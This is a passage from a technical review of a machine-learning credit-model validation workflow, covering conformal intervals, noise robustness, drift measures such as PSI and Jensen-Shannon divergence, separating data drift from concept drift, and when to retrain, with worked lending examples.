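For 90% coverage, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest residual is 18 percentage points, so a predicted loss of 60% gets an interval from 42% to 78%. On a $10,000 balance, that is a loss of $4,200 to $7,800.

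The method works because, if the new loan comes from the same population as the calibration loans, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The residual therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest calibration residual. This holds even for a bad model, but its large residuals make the intervals wide.

The 90% coverage is an average over many possible calibration sets. With only 19 loans, the bank has roughly a one in 20 chance of getting an interval whose true coverage is below 78%, so a real calibration set should be much larger. The bank also needs a third set of data to check the result. MAPIE's *Split and Cross Conformalization*, a guide to another Python toolbox, reserves this test set until all modelling choices are final. In PiML's *Reliability* example, which again uses bicycle rentals, intervals with a 90% target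 covered 90.14% of outcomes.

The coverage is also an average over all borrowers. If 90% of the loans are to salaried employees and 10% are to the self-employed, intervals that cover 94% of the first group and only 54% of the second still have 90% coverage overall. The validator should therefore measure coverage by segment, with the same precautions against chance findings as before. A bank with enough data can also calibrate the intervals separately for important segments.

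The basic method also gives every loan an interval of the same width, so it can't show where predictions are especially uncertain, which is what Sudjianto and Zhang want to find. They briefly mention a remedy, combining conformal prediction with quantile regression. The bank trains a model to predict a low and a high value for each loan, then uses the calibration set to widen or narrow that range. Harder cases can then get wider intervals, but the 90% guarantee still holds only on average across loans.

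Paul and Schaffer (2024), in *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists*, stress that the guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Loan data often violate this condition because lending standards and the economy change. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty for Credit Scores* warns that supervisors will rightly consider a claim of 95% coverage overstated if the calibration data are ordered in time. Sudjianto and Zhang mention "statistical guarantees" without stating that they depend on exchangeability, although their workflow covers resilience to changing conditions separately.

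### Yes-or-no outcomes

For a default model, conformal methods can produce a prediction set instead of an interval of this kind. The set lists the plausible outcomes for a borrower ("repays", "defaults" or both). If it includes both, the model cannot separate them for that borrower. An interval is unsuitable because the borrower either defaults or does not, so a range from 2% to 8% around a default probability would contain neither outcome.

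Prediction sets are of little use to a bank when defaults are rare. If 3% of borrowers default, a procedure that always predicts repayment covers 97% of outcomes and meets a 90% coverage target without identifying any defaults. Calibrating separately on past defaulters and non-defaulters would avoid this, but the bank would need enough past defaults to calibrate on.

Calibration checks are usually more useful for lending. The validator groups loans by predicted probability of default and compares each group's average prediction with its actual default rate. Of 1,000 loans with a predicted probability near 5%, about 50 should default. PiML plots this comparison as a reliability diagram, but only for models that predict categories.

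Sudjianto and Zhang also recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). Lower is better, but the score is harder to interpret by segment. If the model correctly gives everyone in one segment a 3% chance of default and everyone in another a 10% chance, the expected scores are 0.029 and 0.09. The second segment looks about three times as bad even though both sets of probabilities are right.

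### Robustness to noise

Robustness is how well a model's performance holds when its inputs change slightly. PiML's *Robustness* page describes a test that adds random noise to the test cases, runs the model again and compares the new predictions with the original outcomes. The test repeats this ten times at each noise level. By default, the noise for a numerical input follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is a chosen fraction of the input's standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, a 5% noise level changes most incomes by $1,500 or less.

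This can produce impossible values, such as 1.2 missed payments. PiML can instead add noise to a value's rank and convert the result back into a value that occurs in the data. A small change in rank can still change the value a lot. In the guide's example, a list of ten numbers from 1 to 50, it turns a 3 into a 40 because no values lie between them. For an input with categories, such as loan purpose, the software picks some cases at random and redraws their category according to how common each category is.

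The test assumes that adding noise to the inputs doesn't change the true outcome. This is reasonable for recording errors, since a typing mistake in a borrower's income doesn't affect their ability to repay. It is less reasonable for larger noise, because the altered data can describe a different borrower. A model that gives everyone a 3% chance of default is perfectly robust but useless, so the validator has to consider both robustness and accuracy.

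Sudjianto and Zhang say that a small change in income should not lead to a dramatically different loan decision. But any model with a cut-off will do so for some applicants. Under the simple formula at the start of the report, an applicant with no missed payments has a default probability of 7.9% if they spend 31% of income on debt and 8.3% if they spend 32%. With a limit of 8%, the bank would approve them at 31% and refuse them at 32%. If a small change in income made the probability jump, say from 8% to 20%, that would be better evidence of a fault.

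PiML can also restrict the test to the cases with the largest residuals, such as the worst 30%. Performance on these cases will look poor even without noise, because the software selected them for their errors. The validator should look at how much performance worsens as noise increases.

### What noise did to boosted trees

The main evidence Sudjianto and Zhang cite for this test is their own earlier work. In *Enhancing Robustness of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees through One-Hot Encoding and Regularization*, Cui, Sudjianto and colleagues (2023) trained XGBoost models on 80% of each of three public datasets, then added noise to the other 20%, five times at each noise level. On California house prices, the mean squared error rose from 0.154 without noise to 0.202 at the 2% level and 0.324 at the 5% level.

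They also tried a remedy. Each tree in an XGBoost model sorts cases into final groups, called leaves, and adds a fixed amount, the leaf's weight, to the prediction. The model is therefore a linear formula in which every leaf is a yes-or-no input. Cui and colleagues kept the leaves but recalculated their weights with a ridge or LASSO penalty. The table compares the mean squared error (lower is better) of XGBoost without these penalties with that of the most heavily penalised ridge version.

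| Dataset and noise level | XGBoost, no noise | XGBoost, with noise | Ridge version, no noise | Ridge version, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing noise, 5% | 0.032 | 0.156 | 0.029 | 0.117 |
| California house prices, 5% | 0.154 | 0.324 | 0.170 | 0.287 |
| Bicycle rentals, 10% | 0.159 | 0.349 | 0.161 | 0.342 |

The remedy reduced the error under noise by 25% on the first dataset, 11% on the second and only 2% on the third. On house prices, it also made predictions worse when there was no noise. Cui and colleagues write that, when there is noise, the heavily penalised versions always beat an XGBoost model with built-in penalties, but their results contain exceptions. With 2% noise on house prices, the heavily penalised LASSO version had an error of 0.211, against 0.201 for XGBoost with penalties.

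None of the datasets concerns banking, and all three outcomes are numerical, so the study gives little indication of how a model that predicts loan defaults would respond. The noise test also assumes that outcomes stay the same when inputs change slightly, which is doubtful for the house-price data. The inputs include latitude and longitude, and noise at the 5% level moves a district by around 10 kilometres. Prices differ over that distance, so part of the increase in error comes from the test itself.

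### Two meanings of "benign overfitting"

Sudjianto and Zhang present the noise test as a defence against "benign overfitting", which they describe as fitting noise in the training data and then failing on new data. That is ordinary overfitting. In learning theory, overfitting is called benign when a model fits its training data perfectly, noise included, and still predicts new cases well.

Cui and colleagues use "benign overfitting" in the usual sense and ask whether it is really harmless. On the house-price data, they made XGBoost models steadily more complex while keeping each tree's contribution small. The test error did not start rising as complexity grew. When they added 5% noise to the test inputs, the error fell at first and then rose. This supports the claim that extra complexity may do harm when the inputs contain errors, even if it does none on clean test data, which is a narrower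 claim than the one in the 2024 paper. A validator who reads "benign overfitting" in that paper should take it to mean this hidden sensitivity to noise.

### Faults planted in a synthetic scorecard

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) cites Sudjianto and Zhang's paper as a practice guide and supplies a small set of test cases with known faults, made up of six versions of one invented credit scorecard. The test cases are meant to measure whether AI agents find anything that fixed software checks miss, but the paper does not yet evaluate an AI agent on them. Because all the data are synthetic, the test cases can show that a check catches a certain fault but not how often banks make that mistake.

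In one case, the developer's note describes the model's calibration as acceptable, but one segment has 45 defaults against 20 expected. The pack's fixed checks missed this until Ahmadi Achachlouei added one that compares actual with expected defaults in each segment.

Another case concerns the code that the bank runs after approval. The scorecard groups borrowers by utilisation, the share of available credit they use, with a boundary at 80%. The specification puts a borrower at exactly 80% in the highest group, but the deployed code puts them in the middle one, which understates their default probability by 4.6 percentage points. The bank would still refuse the borrower, so a check that compared only decisions would also miss the fault.

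None of the three tests in this section would find this fault if the validator ran them on the developer's predictions, because the developer's code is correct. Even on the deployed code, random noise would almost never produce a value of exactly 80%. Ahmadi Achachlouei's software found the fault by running a reference version and the deployed version on the same 40 inputs, chosen to include the boundaries and values just above and below them. This comparison is a form of process verification, which Sudjianto and Zhang's workflow largely omits.

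## How does the workflow test for changing conditions, before and after deployment?

Resilience is how well a model performs when the population and the economy change. The noise test, which alters a borrower's data slightly, assumes that they stay the same. To test resilience before deployment, Sudjianto and Zhang recommend measuring performance in separate periods, comparing segments, and simulating extreme conditions such as a downturn.

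An advantage of testing a model on separate periods is that the changes between them really happened. A bank could build its default model on loans from 2018 to 2020 and test it on each later year. But the test covers only the conditions of those years, so a bank that has lent only while unemployment was low can't learn from it how the model would perform when unemployment is high.

A bank can simulate a downturn that goes beyond its experience, but it then has no outcomes to compare with the predictions. Under the formula from the start of the report, a borrower with no missed payments who spends 30% of income on debt has an estimated default probability of 7.6%. If higher interest rates push that share to 40%, the estimate rises to 11.9%. The simulation doesn't show whether 11.9% is right. The simulation assumes the formula still holds in a downturn, when people with the same debts may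 default more often because they lose their jobs.

### Difficult samples drawn from past data

PiML's *Resilience* page describes four ways to pick out difficult cases from the existing test data.

| Scenario | How the software chooses the cases | Same cases for every model? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst sample | Ranks test cases by the size of the model's residual and takes the largest | No |
| Hard sample | Trains an XGBoost model, marks the 30% of test cases it predicts worst, trains a second model to recognise such cases from their inputs, and takes the ones that model rates hardest | Yes |
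| Outer sample | Takes the test cases farthest from the average of the training inputs | Yes |
| Worst cluster | Groups similar training cases, measures performance on the test cases in each group, and takes the worst group | No |

Accuracy on the worst sample, the cases with the largest residuals, adds almost no information beyond overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right about 82 of every 100 customers, using a cut-off of 50%. The 18 wrong predictions always have larger residuals than the right ones, so all 18 fall among the worst 30 cases. Accuracy there must be 12 out of 30, or 40%, as it would be for any other model with 82% accuracy. Comparing the inputs of the worst cases with those of the rest is more useful. In PiML's example, which uses Taiwanese credit-card data, the two groups differ most in a repayment variable, so a change in customers' repayment behaviour deserves particular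 attention.

The hard sample avoids choosing cases by the tested model's own errors, but the second XGBoost model ranks the same test cases it learned from, so some may look hard only by chance. The outer sample can include cases that are unusual but easy to predict. For example, a borrower with a huge income and no debts is far from the average and very likely to repay. In the credit-card example, performance on the outer sample rises and falls with no clear pattern as the sample grows.

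PiML can also hold one input roughly fixed by taking the worst cases within each of its ranges, for example the worst 20% in every age group. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, developed a more formal version in which the user chooses which variables may change and which must keep their distribution. The method then finds the subgroup of a given size with the highest expected error. It selects borrowers by their characteristics, not by whether their outcomes happened to be surprising. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, instead estimate how small a subgroup can be before its error might exceed an acceptable level.

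All these methods reuse cases the bank already has. They can show what would happen if difficult borrowers became more common, but Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a single dataset cannot show how a model performs in situations the dataset does not contain. Their example is testing an intensive-care model only on emergency-department data. Likewise, the worst 10% of loans from a period of low unemployment cannot show how a model would perform when unemployment is high.

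### Measuring data drift

After deployment, the bank has to wait a year before it can back-test a 12-month default model. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that banks therefore also check whether new customers resemble those in the development data, which can give an earlier warning.

Suppose half the borrowers in the development data earned $40,000 and half earned $80,000, but the split among new borrowers is 70/30. The table gives four measures of this change. F and G are the cumulative distributions (the share of borrowers at or below each income), and p and q are the shares in each income group before and after. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which gives a different result if you swap p and q.

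| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic | Largest gap between F and G | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein distance | Total area between F and G | $8,000 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2 | 0.021 |
| Population stability index (PSI) | Σ (p − q) ln(p/q) | 0.169 |

Of these measures, only the Wasserstein distance is in dollars. Turning the old distribution into the new one means moving 20% of borrowers down by $40,000, an average of $8,000 across all borrowers. To compare several inputs at once, Sudjianto and Zhang list energy distance, maximum mean discrepancy, Mahalanobis distance and the error in reconstructing cases from a compressed version. These can detect a change in how inputs combine, such as high debts becoming concentrated among low earners.

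### Jensen-Shannon divergence is not PSI

Sudjianto and Zhang incorrectly write that Jensen-Shannon divergence is "also known as" PSI. PSI is the sum of the two KL divergences between p and q, here 0.087 + 0.082 = 0.169, while Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average. The *Data Quality (Drift Test)* page of their PiML software guide defines PSI correctly.

The mistake matters because banks use these numbers to decide when to investigate. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, show that for small changes Jensen-Shannon divergence is about one eighth of PSI. A bank that investigates any PSI above 0.10 would investigate the change from 50/50 to 70/30. If it applied the same threshold to Jensen-Shannon divergence, it would not investigate until the split reached about 90/10, when PSI is already 0.88.

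Jensen-Shannon divergence can also be misread because its scale depends on the base of the logarithm. Sudjianto and Zhang give it a range of 0 to 1, which is correct for base 2. With natural logarithms, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69 (Ba, 2026, *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*). The result in the table would be 0.030 in base 2.

### Choosing a threshold

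Sudjianto and Zhang recommend setting a threshold for reviewing the model but don't suggest a number. A common rule treats a PSI below 0.10 as no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more as a substantial change. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) describes another convention, with thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10. The example's PSI of 0.169 is a small change under the first rule and a reason to recalibrate under the second.

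Neither rule accounts for sample size. If nothing has changed, PSI × nm/(n + m), where n and m are the two sample sizes, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. With ten bins and 200 borrowers in each sample, PSI therefore exceeds 0.169 by chance about one time in 20. With 10,000 borrowers in each, the equivalent value is 0.0034.

But in a large bank, a statistical test alone would flag too many trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider samples of 100,000 in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly anyone would call the population unstable. The bank should check both that a change is larger than chance would produce and that it is large enough to matter. For the second check, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest reporting how much the two distributions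 overlap. The overlap is 80% in the income example, and the measure is easy to explain to managers.

PSI also depends on the bins. It becomes infinite if a category, such as a new loan purpose, appears in only one sample, whereas Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite. PiML uses ten bins of equal width by default. Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise against equal widths for skewed default probabilities, because some bins may be nearly empty. They prefer bins with equal numbers of cases.

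A drift alarm does not establish that the model has become less accurate. In another example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on everyone. A model that uses recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk now predicts higher risk, even though the customers are the same. Conversely, two inputs can drift in ways that cancel out in the average predicted default rate, so a bank that monitors only that average will miss both changes.

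### Separating data drift from concept drift

If performance falls, the cause may be data drift, a change in who applies, or concept drift, a change in how likely similar people are to default. Sudjianto and Zhang propose a method for telling them apart:

1. For each new case with a known outcome, find the most similar cases in the validation or test data from development.
2. Calculate the model's residuals for the new cases and for the matched development cases.
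3. Compare the two distributions of residuals with a statistical test, such as the KS test.
4. If they are similar, attribute the fall in performance to data drift. If they differ, conclude that concept drift has occurred.

Suppose a model gives high-debt borrowers a 10% chance of default and low-debt borrowers a 2% chance, and both figures were right during development. High-debt borrowers made up 20% of the development data but hold half of 1,000 new loans. Even if the model is still right about each group, the overall default rate rises from 3.6% to 6%, and the average squared error rises from 0.034 to 0.055. Development cases matched to the new loans are also half high-debt, so 60 of every 1,000 defaulted. If 60 of the new loans default too, the change is data drift. If 16% of high-debt borrowers now default, 90 of the new loans default, which indicates concept drift.

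The recommended KS test would miss this difference. The largest gap between the two distributions of residuals is 0.03, and with 1,000 cases in each group, a gap must be about 0.06 to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the numbers of defaults works better, since the difference between 90 and 60 is about 2.5 standard errors. That figure assumes 1,000 different matched cases, so the evidence is weaker if the same few high-debt borrowers are matched many times.

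### Problems with matching

A new case's nearest neighbour in the development data may not be close. If no one in that data spent more than 45% of income on debt, the method will match a new borrower at 60% with someone at 45% or below. The model may predict badly for the new borrower because the development data included no one similar, but a bank using this method would attribute the error to concept drift. The bank should set a maximum distance for a match and report how many new cases have no neighbour within it.

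Similarity depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a new borrower earns $40,000 and has missed no payments. One possible match earns $40,100 and has missed three payments, and another earns $41,000 and has missed none. With raw numbers, Euclidean (straight-line) distance picks the first, because a $100 difference in income counts for far more than three missed payments. Mahalanobis distance, which Sudjianto and Zhang also suggest, adjusts for each input's spread and for correlations between inputs, but an input unrelated to default can still affect the match. A validator should repeat the comparison with more than one measure to see whether the conclusion holds.

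Matching also needs complete outcomes. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest testing a credit model on data from the most recent quarter, but if the model forecasts default within 12 months, loans made in that quarter can't be used yet. Including them early would distort the result, because the bank learns of a default as soon as it happens but has to wait the full 12 months to confirm that a borrower hasn't defaulted.

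A change in something the bank doesn't record can look like concept drift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023, since published in *Operations Research*) describes a model trained on West Virginia data to predict who had a job, without education as an input. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Much of the drop appeared to come from a change in how the inputs related to employment. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In a similar case, a bank would do better to collect the missing input than to retrain the model on the inputs it already has.

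### Why better results after retraining do not prove concept drift

Sudjianto and Zhang also suggest retraining the model on recent data and comparing it with the original on the same test set. They treat a significant improvement as a sign of concept drift, but Cai and colleagues show that retraining can improve accuracy without concept drift. They trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population, so the relation between inputs and employment was the same and only the mix of ages differed. Training on people of all ages still raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

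In a second test, the training data included all ages but too many young people. Weighting the existing cases to match the general population raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. A bank whose borrowers have changed in this way could see the same kind of gain after retraining.

Sudjianto and Zhang also say that a significant difference between the two models' predictions indicates a changed relation. But models trained on different samples from the same population often disagree about individuals, as work on predictive multiplicity has shown. A failure to improve doesn't rule out concept drift either, because the bank may have too few recent defaults for a model to learn the new relation.

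### Splitting the loss of performance

Cai and colleagues' own method estimates how much of a fall in performance comes from each kind of change. They train a classifier to tell development cases from new ones and give the most weight to cases that are hard to classify. The weighted cases represent a shared population of the kinds of people common in both datasets. The method then splits the rise in error into three steps. The table applies it to the earlier example, in which high-debt borrowers go from 20% to 50% of loans and their default rate rises from 10% to 16%. In the shared population, 32% are high-debt.

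| Population and default rates | Average squared error | Increase | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development borrowers, old rates | 0.034 | | |
| Shared population, old rates | 0.042 | 0.008 | Data drift |
| Shared population, new rates | 0.057 | 0.015 | Concept drift |
| New borrowers, new rates | 0.079 | 0.022 | Data drift |

Nearest-neighbour matching makes the comparison among the new borrowers, half of whom are high-debt, and would put the effect of concept drift at 0.024 instead of 0.015. Both calculations are correct, but they measure the effect in different populations. A bank that wants to know how much concept drift affects its current portfolio would prefer the larger figure.

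The decomposition has a clear advantage when new cases have no close match among the old ones. The classifier can easily identify a borrower who spends 60% of income on debt as new, so that borrower gets almost no weight in the concept-drift step, and any large error is counted in the last step. However, the last step can't show whether the model fails on such borrowers because they are unfamiliar or because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed for them too. Banks must also still wait for the outcomes of new cases before they can use the method.

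Sudjianto and Zhang recommend tracking residuals by segment to detect concept drift that affects only part of a portfolio. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) introduces a method that searches for subgroups where performance has fallen sharply, then for the variables that explain the fall. An expert must set the minimum subgroup size and the minimum fall in advance so that the search doesn't report trivial cases.

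### When to recalibrate, retrain or revalidate

Sudjianto and Zhang combine scheduled tests, usually quarterly or annual, with revalidation after events such as new regulations, large market changes, a change in interest rates or problems found through monitoring. Drift in an important input can also prompt a review. Sudjianto and Zhang don't say how much interest rates must change to trigger revalidation, so each bank has to set a threshold or risk revalidating the same models after every small change.

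The smallest fix is recalibration, which adjusts the model's parameters to fit new data. In its simplest form, it adds the same amount to every borrower's score, which corrects the overall default rate without changing how borrowers rank. In the example, raising every score until the average prediction matches the actual rate of 9% would give high-debt borrowers about 15% and low-debt borrowers about 3%, but the true rates are 16% and 2%. To correct both, the bank has to change how much debt affects the model's predictions, which normally means retraining.

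Sudjianto and Zhang reserve retraining from scratch for cases where recalibration is not enough, typically after substantial drift. Data drift alone doesn't always call for it. If more of a bank's borrowers have high debts but the model is still right about borrowers with and without them, the bank can keep the model and plan for higher losses. Full revalidation goes further than retraining and includes a fresh look at the model's assumptions, new back-tests, and stress tests under several economic scenarios.

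Sudjianto and Zhang warn that models that update continuously as new data arrive can overfit to short-term noise. Suppose a bank makes 200 loans a month and expects 3%, or six, to default. By chance alone, about one month in 12 will produce ten or more defaults. A model that gives too much weight to the latest results would then raise its estimates of default risk and might refuse good applicants. The bank would never see those applicants repay, so it would have less evidence to correct the mistake. To guard against this, the bank can limit the size of each update. It can also keep a frozen copy of the last validated version and compare the two on later loans once their outcomes are complete.
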